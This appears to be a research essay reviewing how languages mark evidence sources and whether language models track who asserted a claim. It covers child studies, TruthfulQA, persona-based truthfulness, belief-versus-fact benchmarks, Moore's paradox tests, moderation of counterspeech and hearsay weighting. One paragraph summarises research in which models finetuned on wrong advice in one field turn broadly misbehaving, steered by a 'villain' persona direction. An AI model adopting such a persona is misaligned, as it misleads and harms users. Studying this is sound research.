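Studies of children have found similar results. *Evidentiality in language and cognition* (Papafragou, Li and colleagues, 2007) compared 93 Korean-speaking and 38 English-speaking children aged three and four. Korean has a verb ending for direct evidence, *-e*, and one for hearsay, *-tay*. The children looked inside a paper dollhouse or listened to someone describe its contents. They then had to say how they knew what was inside, and judge which of two characters would know. Korean speakers answered 81% of the questions correctly and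 English speakers 77%, with no significant effect of language.

Among the Korean children, those who used *-tay* more often for hearsay were also better at identifying sources, even after the researchers allowed for age (a correlation of 0.43). The English-speaking children had no such ending to learn but improved just as much between three and four, so the correlation may not mean that learning the ending taught the Korean children about sources. Papafragou and colleagues conclude that both groups improved because they were coming to understand what other people know.

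Findings on Turkish children are similar. Tosun and Vaid describe a comparison in which Turkish four-year-olds did better at source monitoring than English-speaking ones, but the difference disappeared by age six. However, the two groups came from separate studies with different conditions. In *Does evidentiality support source monitoring and false belief understanding?* (2023), Kandemirci, Theakston and colleagues gave the same tasks to 50 children from each language. The Turkish children averaged 57% on source monitoring, and the English-speaking children averaged 61%. Among the Turkish children, those who used *-DI* correctly for events they had witnessed tended to score higher.

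A speaker's reason for remembering a source may matter more than whether their grammar marks it. *Anticipating disagreement enhances source memory in English- and Turkish-speaking preschool children* (Baer, Langenhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested 160 children who expected to talk to someone who would agree or disagree with them. When they expected disagreement, four-year-olds in both languages were better at remembering that they had seen something than that they had heard about it. Three-year-olds showed this pattern only if they spoke Turkish, so the language may have had some effect.

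Overall, these studies give little reason to think that obligatory marking improves people's memory for sources. Listeners still learn about the source from a marker when they hear the claim, and readers can look back at a written one. But readers can also see the marker and remember only the claim. A model could likewise retain claims from its training data but lose the source labels that developers had added.

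### Training text as a mixture of speakers

The argument that models should track sources starts from their training objective, which requires them to predict text from many speakers, including ones who contradict each other. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the US health agency CDC, which writes that most studies suggest COVID vaccines are safe, and the conspiracy website InfoWars, which claims that contaminants in the shots can trigger cancer.

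Suppose that each text comes from one source *s*. The probability of a text is then a sum over all the sources that might have written it:

P(text) = Σ*ₛ* P(*s*) × P(text | *s*)

Here P(*s*) is the share of text that comes from source *s*, and P(text | *s*) is the probability that this source would write the text. Once a model has read the beginning of a document, it can improve its predictions by changing the weights:

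P(next word | context) = Σ*ₛ* P(*s* | context) × P(next word | context, *s*)

Suppose that 70% of the texts that discuss whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis are casual posts and 30% are medical pages. The claim that it causes arthritis (it doesn't seem to) appears in 90% of the casual posts and 10% of the medical pages. With no clue to the source, the probability that the next text makes the claim is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. If the text opens in a style that is nine times as common on medical pages as in casual posts, the probability that it is a medical page rises from 30% to 79%, and the probability that it makes the claim falls to about 26%.

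A model that ignored the style would predict both kinds of text badly, so training rewards models for detecting who is likely to be writing. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that language models infer properties of the writer this way. But the formula doesn't require a model to keep a list of authors. A model could also sort writers by spelling or dialect rather than reliability, if that predicted the text equally well.

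### Imitative falsehoods

Even a perfect model of this mixture would often produce falsehoods. If a question usually appears in casual posts, the most probable continuation is what such a post would say. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model gives because they were common in its training text. More training can make these errors worse, because a better predictor reproduces popular misconceptions more faithfully.

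The TruthfulQA benchmark has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, such as the belief that blood type affects personality. The best model in the original tests answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. Those models are now several generations old, and a 2022 follow-up by Wei and colleagues found that truthfulness rose again beyond a certain size. The questions have been public for years, so a recent model's high score may partly reflect answers in its training data.

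Changing which speaker a model imitates can change its answers without teaching it new facts. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which models became more truthful when prompted to answer as a professor. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was only slightly better than its predecessor on TruthfulQA after pretraining, but much better after finetuning with human feedback. One explanation is that pretraining had taught the model both the myths and the corrections, and finetuning changed which it gave.

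An answer can attribute a claim correctly and still mislead the reader. "According to a popular health blog, cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" is true if the blog says so, but a reader who asked about their joints may come away with a false belief, just as a listener takes an unchallenged Quechua *-si* report as something the speaker accepts. The attribution lets the reader check the blog, but a truthful speaker also needs some idea of how often the blog is right.

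### Truthfulness as a trait of certain authors

No author is right about everything, and many are right only within one subject. Joshi and colleagues hypothesize that a model could still learn something general about truth because truthful authors resemble one another, for instance in formality or in the facts they agree on. The model can therefore group these authors into what the paper calls a persona. In terms of the mixture formula, each persona produces a range of authors, and each author produces text. A model that places an unfamiliar text in the truthful group can then predict that the text will be accurate, even on subjects where the training data included nothing by that author.

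They first tested this on Alpaca, an early finetuned chatbot model. They trained probes to predict whether Alpaca's answer to a TruthfulQA question would be truthful, using its activations from before it began answering. The best probe reached an F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, of about 65%. That was above chance but far from reliable. The probe may have picked up on the question's style or on a false assumption in it, since the model had processed only the question at that point.

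They then finetuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 164. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before finetuning and 74% afterwards. The researchers' own ratings rose from 32% to 58%. Finetuning on false answers reduced the automatic score to 10%. The test questions concerned different facts, so the model couldn't have learned the answers directly from the finetuning examples. The same amount of finetuning on two ordinary question sets brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain either.

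Part of the gain could come from patterns in TruthfulQA, where many questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful finetuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Finetuning on false answers lowered it to 31%. There is therefore stronger evidence that a model can learn a general habit of giving false answers than that it can learn one of giving true answers.

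Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic to find out whether such habits depend on the training data. Each equation began with the name of an agent, and each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning and 1 under its false one. In one version, some agents used the true meanings at least 80% of the time for every operator, and others used them at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each agent was truthful about some operators and untruthful about others, with little overlap between agents.

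The researchers then introduced agents whose equations covered only three of the four operators, and tested what the model predicted for the fourth. When the data contained a consistently truthful group, the model predicted that a truthful newcomer would be truthful about the fourth operator too. Without such a group, it predicted that the most truthful newcomer would be wrong, because the most similar agent in its training data was wrong about that operator. The training data included the true meaning of every operator in both versions, but nothing in the second version connected these meanings to one another.

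Probes could also recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever agent's name came first. Depending on the agent, they recovered the true answer 92% to 100% of the time and the false one 79% to 96% of the time, compared with less than 48% for answers to unrelated operations. This suggests that the small model computed both answers and then selected one based on the agent. If large models work similarly, finetuning could make them more truthful by changing which answer they select. However, the arithmetic is much simpler than real text. Every equation named its agent, and the true and false answers were equally easy to compute.

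In later work at OpenAI, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) finetuned models on wrong advice in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. The models then behaved badly on unrelated questions. The researchers found a direction in the activations that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it produced the bad behaviour, and weakening it reduced that behaviour. This supports the idea that models learn types of speaker and extend them to new subjects, though the type here was malicious rather than mistaken. Experiments that plant reliable and unreliable sources in the training data test the hypothesis more directly.

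### Ten sources or ten copies

Knowing who made a claim also affects how much evidence a learner has for it. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and each source is twice as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. In odds, the starting point is 1 to 9. Each independent assertion doubles the first number, so after *k* of them

odds that the claim is true = 2*ᵏ* to 9.

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and each source is twice as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. One assertion raises the odds that the claim is true to 2 to 9, or about 18%. Ten assertions from independent sources raise them to 1,024 to 9, or about 99%. If nine of the ten are copies of the first, the probability stays at about 18%, because the copiers would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true.

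| Independent sources among ten assertions | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 7 | 93% |
| 10 | 99% |

A learner that can't tell sources apart sees ten assertions in every row, so it has to give the same answer each time. If it counts them all as independent, a press release reprinted by ten websites will convince it. Being sceptical protects it from this, but also makes it doubt claims that have independent support. Suppose sources assert a claim with probability 80% if it is true and 40% if it is false, and half of all claims spread by copying. Ten matching assertions are then so much more likely to be copies that the learner's best estimate of the probability that the claim is true is about 20%, even when ten separate witnesses agree.

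Pretraining has no step that separates these cases. Each copy of a sentence contributes to the average loss that training minimises, so ten copies count roughly ten times as much as one. Developers usually remove exact duplicates from training data, but this can miss a rewritten press release. Repetition within a prompt can also influence models, according to work that Jhang reviews.

A model can't learn what is true from consistency alone, because agreement between statements is good evidence only if their sources are independent. True statements should fit together because they describe the same world, while mistakes tend to differ. Two witnesses who invent a car's number plate, for example, will rarely invent the same one unless they have spoken to each other. A conspiracy theory can also be very consistent if its followers copy from one another. The model therefore still needs to know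 something about the sources.

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied what a learner could work out from assertions in text. Their hypothetical learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always gets a correct answer. They proved that if expressions keep the same value in every context, the learner can work out which ones are equivalent. They also constructed a class of languages, based on the programming language Python, in which values change with context and no program can do this in general. They studied meaning rather than truth, and made no strong claims about ordinary language. Still, a language model has to deal with false assertions, which their learner never encounters. And "the bridge is closed" can be true in one town and false in another, so a model that compares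 such sentences for consistency first needs to know where and when each author was writing.

Reliable sources can also share a mistake. For decades biology textbooks stated that human cells have 48 chromosomes. Most repeated a count that the zoologist Theophilus Painter published in 1923, and researchers who looked for themselves often reported the number they expected. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan counted 46. A learner that trusted textbooks over casual posts would have answered 48. Knowing that the textbooks relied on a few old counts would have given it reason to be less confident in 48 and to change its answer quickly once better counts appeared, though it still wouldn't have known the right number.

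## Can models tell an asserted sentence from a quoted or believed one?

A model that reads "Ana believes that the bridge is closed" as "the bridge is closed" drops the source, so it can't take Ana's reliability into account. Researchers test for this mistake by asking models what follows from such sentences, whether the sentences make sense, and what the speaker believes. Chatbots from 2023 often failed these tests. Models from 2026 can usually tell the two kinds of sentence apart, but some still answer a question about what a person believes as if it were about whether the belief is true.

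### Early tests

Linguists built the first large measures of speaker commitment by having people label text by hand. FactBank (2009), by Roser Saurí and James Pustejovsky, marks how certain the events in news articles are, and according to whom. In "Ana said that the council had closed the bridge", the closure is certain according to Ana, while the journalist takes no position. CommitmentBank (2019), by Marie-Catherine de Marneffe, Mandy Simons and Judith Tonhauser, covers harder cases, in which a clause is inside a question, a negation, a conditional or a sentence with a word like "might". People rated how committed each speaker was to the truth of the clause.

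Ross and Pavlick (2019), in *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?*, used natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They tested people and BERT, a 2018 Google model, on 1,500 sentence pairs with 137 verbs. Both tended to infer that the clause after the verb was true. This may be a sensible guess for people, but it is an error if the task is to decide what follows from the sentence alone.

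Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, gave the chatbots of the time pairs of texts and asked whether, given the first, the second was true, false or neutral (impossible to tell). In 900 pairs, the first text contained an adverb such as "allegedly" or "reportedly" and the second left it out. The right answer for these pairs was always "neutral", and people chose it for all 100 pairs in a sample. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 chose it 70% of the time and the June version 38%. No other model reached 20%.

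Basmov and colleagues also put sentences after 23 expressions, including "hope", "think" and "believe", that leave open whether the sentence is true. For instance, "I suspect a balloon hit a light post" doesn't imply that something hit a light post. People never made this kind of inference. The March version of GPT-4 made it 55% of the time, and the updated June version made it 97% of the time.

These models are now several generations old. In 2026 Jhang found that most of the newer models tested changed their probability estimates less after "Someone said that" than after a plain statement of the same information.

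### Moore's paradox

A Moorean sentence such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" stops being odd when the speaker is reading the first half from a worksheet, so a model has to consider what the speaker is doing with the words. Zheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families on such sentences. They ran each model with and without reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes out before it answers.

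Researchers chose 200 propositions and made three sentences from each by adding "but I don't believe that" (a Moorean sentence), "but it isn't" (a contradiction) or "but that's okay". The models read that someone called Robin had sincerely made the statement, then answered whether it made sense. All of them except Haiku with reasoning accepted the "okay" sentences most often, then the Moorean ones, then the contradictions. People gave the same order in an earlier study. Rewording the Moorean sentences, or putting another clause between the two halves, didn't make any model family accept them more often, so the models weren't just recognising a familiar string of words.

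The researchers then moved Robin to the worksheet exercise in the classroom. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the models accepted each sentence there.

| What Robin says | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The worksheet line, "but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
| The worksheet line, "but that's okay" | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

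In the last row, Robin speaks in the same classroom but isn't reading aloud the words she says she doesn't believe. With reasoning, the models accepted that sentence no more readily than before, so nearly all of the 53-point gain depended on Robin reading aloud the words she then rejected. Without reasoning, the two controls rose by 15 and 10 points, so part of the 40-point gain probably came from the classroom setting.

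### Do models reason about the speaker?

Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models reach these judgements by working out what Robin knows and believes. They used the Rational Speech Act framework, which describes a speaker who chooses words to suit a situation and a listener who works backwards from the words to the situation. If *s* is Robin's situation and *u* is what she says, then

speaker: S(*u* | *s*) ∝ A(*s*, *u*) / N(*u*)

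listener: L(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × S(*u* | *s*).

A(*s*, *u*) is 1 if the rules for what Robin is doing allow her to say *u*, and 0 if they don't. N(*u*) is the number of situations in which *u* is literally true, so the speaker prefers sentences that narrow down the possibilities. P(*s*) is how likely situation *s* was before she spoke.

Literal truth is a poor guide to whether Robin can sensibly say the Moorean sentence, as four situations show.

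| Robin's situation | Is the sentence literally true? | Can she sensibly say it? |
|---|---|---|
| The gate is closed; she has seen it and believes it | No | No |
| The gate is closed; she has no evidence and no opinion | Yes | No |
| The gate is closed and looked closed, but a feeling makes her believe it is open | Yes | Yes, if assertion requires only evidence |
| The gate is open and she knows it, but she is reading "The gate is closed" aloud | No | Yes |

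In the last situation, Robin may say the printed line alone or add her comment. The line is literally true in three of the four situations and the Moorean sentence in two, so their weights are 1/3 and 1/2. The formula gives a 40% chance that she reads only the line and 60% that she adds the comment. In the second situation, the rules of assertion forbid the Moorean sentence, so its probability is zero. If assertion requires only evidence, a listener who hears the Moorean sentence should consider only the last two situations.

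The researchers drew 12 situations from the models' suggestions about why Robin might say such things. Each model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each situation. In separate prompts, it rated how likely each situation was, given what she had said. A model that interprets Robin by reasoning about her as a speaker should rule out every situation in which, by its own ratings, she wouldn't have said the sentence.

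Only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting were consistent throughout. When Robin had evidence for a claim but didn't believe it, the larger Qwen models, Gemma and Haiku predicted that she would deny the claim and would never say the Moorean sentence. But when they were given the sentence, they accepted this same situation as a possible explanation for it. Depending on the model family, models accepted 2% to 34% of the situations they should have ruled out without reasoning, and 27% to 58% with it.

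The written reasoning suggested a different method. Qwen and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. In a sample of 1,741 traces from all the models, when the sentence had no context, the models rejected it in 70% of traces because they recalled the paradox or the rule that asserting something implies believing it. When Robin was reading notes aloud, they accepted the sentence in 83% of traces by reinterpreting it, for instance by taking the first half as a report of the notes. None of the traces contained reasoning from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recognize such sentences as odd but don't derive the oddness from what asserting something requires of a speaker.

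The inconsistency alone doesn't establish this. People understand remarks that they would never expect anyone to make, and the researchers gave the speaker–listener test only to models. A written trace can also omit the computation that produced an answer. The traces do agree with the ratings, though, and relying on a rule led to visible mistakes. When Robin had evidence for a claim but a feeling kept her from believing it, Haiku recalled the rule in every trace and rejected her remark about half the time, even though the context explained it. A rule learned from philosophy papers may work for a famous paradox but help little with unfamiliar ways of reporting or quoting.

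### A user's false beliefs

Mirac Suzgun and colleagues created KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. They released it with a preprint in October 2024 and published the journal version, with results for 24 models, in November 2025. Some questions ask whether a claim is true, with or without an opening such as "I know that". Others ask what the user or a third person believes, with questions like "I believe that the bridge is closed. Do I believe that the bridge is closed?", where the answer is yes whether or not the bridge is closed. Still others nest one person's knowledge inside another's ("James knows that Mary knows").

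Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises the journal results. Models released from May 2024 onwards, starting with GPT-4o, checked facts with an average accuracy of 91.1% on true statements and 91.5% on false ones. They were 34.3% less likely to confirm a user's false belief than a true one, which was little progress from 38.6% for older models. With third-person beliefs ("Mary believes that"), the gap between false and true beliefs shrank from 15.5% in older models to 1.6% in newer ones.

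"Mary believes that" and "I believe that" have the same grammar. A model that couldn't understand a clause after "believe" should fail on both, so the newer models' difficulty must come mostly from something else. They were most likely correcting the user. People who tell a chatbot something false usually benefit from being corrected, and developers train models to do this. Nature Asia reports that the models tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging the belief.

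Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this explanation on ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. They used 1,000 KaBLE statements, half of them false, and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. The correct answer was always "yes", and the other options were "no" and "undeterminable". With "believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the claim was true. The gap grew to 49 points with "am certain" and 50 with "vaguely remember". It was also large with "was told" and "read online", although a person can have been told something false.

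With "I seriously doubt that", the gap reversed, and the models did 14 points better when the claim was false. Fact-checking would explain this. A model that checks facts will answer "yes" when the user doubts a false claim, because the user is right, and "no" when the user doubts a true one.

The models' written reasoning fits this account. When it included a check of the claim, only 25% of answers about false claims were right, compared with 76% when it didn't. Nguyen and Salim then added a reminder that the job was answering the question about the user's belief, "not fact checking". For "believe" and three similar expressions, the reminder raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, while an instruction to check the facts lowered it to 37%. The models could therefore answer the question about belief, but without the reminder they often answered whether the claim was true.

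Models do answer "no" to correct the user, as the objection holds, but that doesn't make "no" a good answer, because they could have commented on the error before choosing "yes". In one example, Gemma 3 12B correctly noted that a claim about the First Crusade was wrong, but it described the question as being about whether the claim was true. It misread the question, even though it had the facts right and could understand the sentence.

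Nguyen and Salim also looked at attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier words as it produces new ones. In nine of the ten models, attention to a false claim was significantly higher when the model answered wrongly. The researchers then reduced that attention while the model was answering. In Llama 3.1 8B, they subtracted 2 from the attention scores for the claim's words, which cuts their weight to about 14% of its previous value before rescaling. The model then confirmed 71% of false beliefs instead of 59%, and its accuracy at recognising the same kind of claim as false fell only from 83% to 80%. The method had little effect on most of the other models, so it is not yet a general remedy.

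The failure matters more in some uses than in others. James Zou, one of KaBLE's creators, told Stanford (2025) that AI needs to recognise misconceptions as people start to use it in education and medicine. A tutor, for example, can't correct a pupil's mistake properly without knowing what the pupil thinks. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a lecturer at Toulouse Business School, told Science Media Centre Spain that a system should first register the user's state of mind and then check the fact if appropriate. This order seems right because the system can still correct the error while keeping track of who believes what.

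### Quoted hate speech and misinformation

A similar problem arises for moderation systems when someone repeats a false or hateful claim to argue against it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, collected posts that used harmful language, each paired with a reply that mentioned it. One reply repeats the claim that a COVID vaccine is "an experimental gene therapy" and calls it inaccurate. The longest run of words shared by a post and its reply averaged about three and a half words.

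When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether each post used or mentioned the harmful language, it mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. When they asked it to moderate the posts directly, it labelled 9% of the replies to hate speech as hate speech and 10% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. The two kinds of error were connected, as GPT-4 flagged 16% of the replies in which it had mistaken mention for use, compared with 5% of the others. An older classifier built to detect fake news flagged 98% of the replies to misinformation, so it was useless for distinguishing them from the misinformation itself.

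Quotation marks didn't help GPT-4, which wrongly flagged 25% of replies to misinformation when the reply contained them and 10% when it didn't. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people tend to quote word for word when the language is especially severe. Few replies had quotation marks, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result gives no sign that GPT-4 used them to recognise that the words were someone else's.

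The subject of a reply also affected the result. GPT-4 labelled 12% of replies defending Jewish people as hate speech, but only 1% of those defending women. Replies to misinformation were more likely to be mislabelled if they contained words such as "mRNA" and "vaccine", and less likely if they contained "fake" or "lies". It is reasonable for a model to use strong words of disapproval, because they make the writer's position clearer, but the name of a group or a vaccine doesn't show whether the writer agrees with the claim.

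The researchers next defined the distinction for GPT-4, told it that mentioning harmful language isn't in itself harmful, gave it worked examples, and asked it to think step by step. Wrongly flagged replies fell from 8.9% to 1.6% for hate speech and from 10.2% to 4.2% for misinformation. Detection of genuinely harmful posts fell by only about two percentage points in both cases. GPT-4 could therefore often make the distinction when the prompt drew attention to it.

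These error rates are out of date, since GPT-4 dates from 2023. The newer models that Zheng and colleagues tested could tell a sentence Robin read aloud from one she asserted, but they were judging whether an innocuous remark made sense. Moderation is harder because the system has to make the same distinction with words it was trained to treat as dangerous.

### Why the answers go wrong

A wrong answer can mean that a model misunderstood the form of the sentence, understood it but answered a question about the world instead, or followed a surface cue. Nguyen and Salim's results for "believe" help distinguish the first two explanations. The last column gives results when the prompt told the model not to check facts.

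| Model | True beliefs confirmed | False beliefs confirmed | False beliefs confirmed, no fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 25% | 66% |

Qwen's errors on false beliefs came from answering about the world instead of the user's belief, not from misreading the question. It nearly always confirmed true beliefs, and one instruction almost eliminated its errors on false ones. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, often failed even when the belief was true. It once answered that nobody could determine a belief the user had just stated. The instruction helped, but a third of Llama's answers were still wrong, so it probably misread the question some of the time. Gemma 3 27B made few errors of either kind and is older than Qwen 3.5, which suggests that newer models don't automatically do better.

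Reliance on surface cues is easiest to see in the 2023 tests. Basmov and colleagues gave the March 2023 version of ChatGPT inferences such as "a balloon hit a light post, so something hit a light post". It accepted 53% of them when the first sentence stood alone, 72% after expressions like "she realized that", which keep the inference valid, and 57% after expressions like "I suspect", which cancel it. Any introductory phrase made it more likely to answer "true". When asked to think step by step, it accepted 8% of the valid inferences after "realized" and 1% of the invalid ones after "suspect". Its score on the invalid inferences was almost perfect only because it answered "neutral" to nearly everything.

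A model can also give the correct answer while ignoring the attribution. ChatGPT correctly answered "neutral" when asked whether "It was reported that every alien used some quarters" established that every alien used coins. But it explained that the second sentence didn't specify which coins the aliens had used, and it ignored the words "it was reported".

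## Do models weigh hearsay and sources as people do?

People usually give a report less weight than something they know for themselves, and even less if they distrust its source. Most models tested in 2026 behave somewhat similarly. They discount anonymous reports a little and follow an expert more readily than a crowd. But when researchers told models which news site a claim came from, the site's reliability had almost no effect on how much the models changed their answers.

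### Turkish verb endings

Turkish allows a direct test because its speakers choose between the past-tense suffix *-DI* and the indirect *-mIş*. Karakaş and Şimşek asked 75 native speakers to supply the missing last word of sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ..." and "According to the lady next door, the water ...". The trusted sources also included the Official Gazette and a hospital notice board, and the distrusted ones included an anonymous Telegram group and a passer-by in the street. A separate study had confirmed that people found the trusted sources more credible.

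About 29% of the answers contained neither suffix. In the rest, speakers chose *-DI* 67.7% of the time for trusted sources and 51.8% for distrusted ones. The information was secondhand in both conditions, so a suffix that marked only the type of source should have been equally common in both. Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that the choice also depends on how strongly the speaker is willing to commit to the claim. They don't think this settles whether *-DI* encodes direct evidence, although their participants often used it for events they had only heard about.

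The researchers then gave 200 sentences of this kind to ten models. One prompt asked for a suitable verb, another asked for a verb in the past tense, and a third offered a choice of two words, one with each suffix. The table gives the percentage of scorable answers that used *-DI*, first for trusted sources and then for distrusted ones.

| | Any verb | Past-tense verb | Choice of two words |
|---|---|---|---|
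| People | 68, 52 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99, 89 | 98, 85 | 79, 66 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned for Turkish | 99, 92 | 100, 98 | 60, 44 |
| Qwen3 32B | 95, 89 | 89, 92 | 81, 77 |
| Orbita | 68, 82 | 76, 58 | 91, 84 |

Google's Gemma 3 27B came closest to the human pattern. It used *-DI* less for distrusted sources under all three prompts, by 10 to 13 percentage points, compared with 16 for people. But when it wrote the verb itself, it used *-DI* far more often than people did. Orbita, a model finetuned on Turkish, used *-DI* more for distrusted sources under the first prompt and less under the second. When the models chose between two words, most shifted slightly in the same direction as people, but no single model's shift was statistically significant after correction for the number of models tested.

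These results are weak evidence about what the best models can do. Karakaş and Şimşek tested none of the leading commercial models. Of the ten they tested, one had only 10 million parameters and another was finetuned for Turkish astrology. Under the first prompt, seven of the ten gave a scorable answer less than a quarter of the time. In the two-word test, *-DI* was always option A, so a model biased toward answering A would seem to prefer that suffix.

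The same choice arises when a model translates into Turkish. An English sentence such as "the water was cut off" doesn't show which suffix to use, so the translator has to work out from the surrounding text how the writer knew. When translating from Turkish, a translator who turns *-mIş* into a plain English past tense drops the hint that the writer wasn't there.

Models have also had trouble choosing words for degrees of certainty. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, used controlled stories to test whether models could match their wording to the strength of the evidence. They found the models' performance limited and not robust, and concluded that readers can't always rely on a model's expressions of uncertainty.

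### "You learned that" and "someone said that"

A model could choose the wrong suffix and still give the right weight to a report it reads. Jhang used English items to test how models weigh reports. Each item described a scene and gave a statement that might be true of it. The model estimated how likely the statement was from the description alone and, in a separate conversation, after reading one extra sentence. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The extra sentence followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

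Every statement had one extra sentence that supported it and one that counted against it. If the model's estimate is *p*₀ at first, *p*₊ after the supporting sentence and *p*₋ after the opposing one, its average movement in the right direction is

*s* = ½[(*p*₊ − *p*₀) + (*p*₀ − *p*₋)] = ½(*p*₊ − *p*₋).

A model that ignored the extra sentences would score zero. Jhang tested 15 set-ups, each a model with particular settings, using 240 pairs of sentences for two small models and 120 for the others. With "you learned", all 15 moved in the right direction, by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points on average. With "someone said that", 13 of them moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less. Of the other two, gpt-oss-120b moved 0.9 points less, which could have been chance, and the small Qwen3.5 4B moved slightly more.

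The table shows the seven set-ups for which Jhang gives the share of moves in the wrong direction.

| Set-up | Movement, "you learned" | Reduction with "someone said" | Wrong-way moves, "you learned" | Wrong-way moves, "someone said" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 18.6 | 2.0 | 14.6% | 17.3% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 16.3% | 22.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 16.3% | 19.2% |
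| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.6 | 4.1 | 6.2% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 5.0% | 7.9% |

The discount is modest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reduced its movement by 14% and GPT-6.1 Sol by 21%. The largest reduction among the 15 set-ups was 37%, by the older Qwen2.5 7B. "Learned", like "know", implies that the sentence is true, so the models gave an unnamed person's word more than 60% of the weight they gave an established fact. More reasoning did not change Gemini 3.8 Flash's discount.

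In all seven set-ups, answers moved in the wrong direction more often after a report. Jhang concludes that a report changes the direction of movement as well as reducing its size, but random variation could explain part of the increase. When Jhang asked the same question twice, the two answers differed by an average of 9.6 points for Qwen3 8B and 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol. If a report reduces a five-point movement to two points, variation of that size will push the answer below its starting point more often.

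The discount also depended on whether the sentence supported or opposed the statement. GPT-6.1 Sol lowered its estimates by 24.7 points when it "learned" something that counted against the statement, but by only 16.5 when someone said it. For supporting sentences, the difference was much smaller (25.9 and 23.3). Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly, while OLMo-2 discounted supporting reports heavily and opposing ones not at all. Jhang noticed these patterns only after seeing the results, so they need a new test.

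Some evidence suggests that hearsay leaves the stronger models less certain. Jhang also asked for five weighted estimates at once and measured their spread. In GPT-6.1 Sol, gpt-oss-120b, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the estimates moved closer together after "you learned" and were 6% to 11% more spread out after "someone said that". Qwen3 8B and OLMo-2 didn't show this pattern. The differences are small, less than two points, but they are what one would expect from a reader who finds hearsay less conclusive.

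### Nineteen ways to say something false

Anonymous hearsay is only one way to weaken a claim. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, compared 19 ways of expressing a belief, which varied in grammatical form, source, certainty and tone. They replaced each of 3,462 facts with a falsehood, such as "London is the capital of France", and expressed each falsehood in all 19 ways.

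After each sentence, a model had to say whether Paris was the capital and, separately, whether London was. It counted as following the context if it rejected Paris and accepted London, and as following its memory if it did the reverse. The measure was

context-following rate = *C* / (*C* + *M*),

where *C* and *M* are the numbers of questions on which the model followed the context and its memory. The researchers counted only facts that the model had answered correctly beforehand. They tested 18 open-weight models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and left out two that knew too few of the facts.

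Appeals to authority ("According to the World Factbook") persuaded the remaining 16 models significantly more than the average expression did. Reports of someone's belief ("My brother believes") and weak claims ("might be") persuaded them less. Unattributed hearsay ("I've heard that") didn't differ significantly from the average.

This ordering looks sensible, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a reporting verb, because the kind of source also varied. The authorities were bodies such as the United Nations and National Geographic, while the believers were neighbours, dentists and taxi drivers. The brother may have been unpersuasive because he only believed the claim, or because he isn't a geographer.

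Several of the most persuasive expressions gave no evidence. Models were more likely to accept a falsehood phrased for a child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London"), as an instruction ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), in formal language or with an emotional appeal. "Suppose London is the capital of France" was persuasive too, though a model that answers "yes" after that may only be answering within the supposition.

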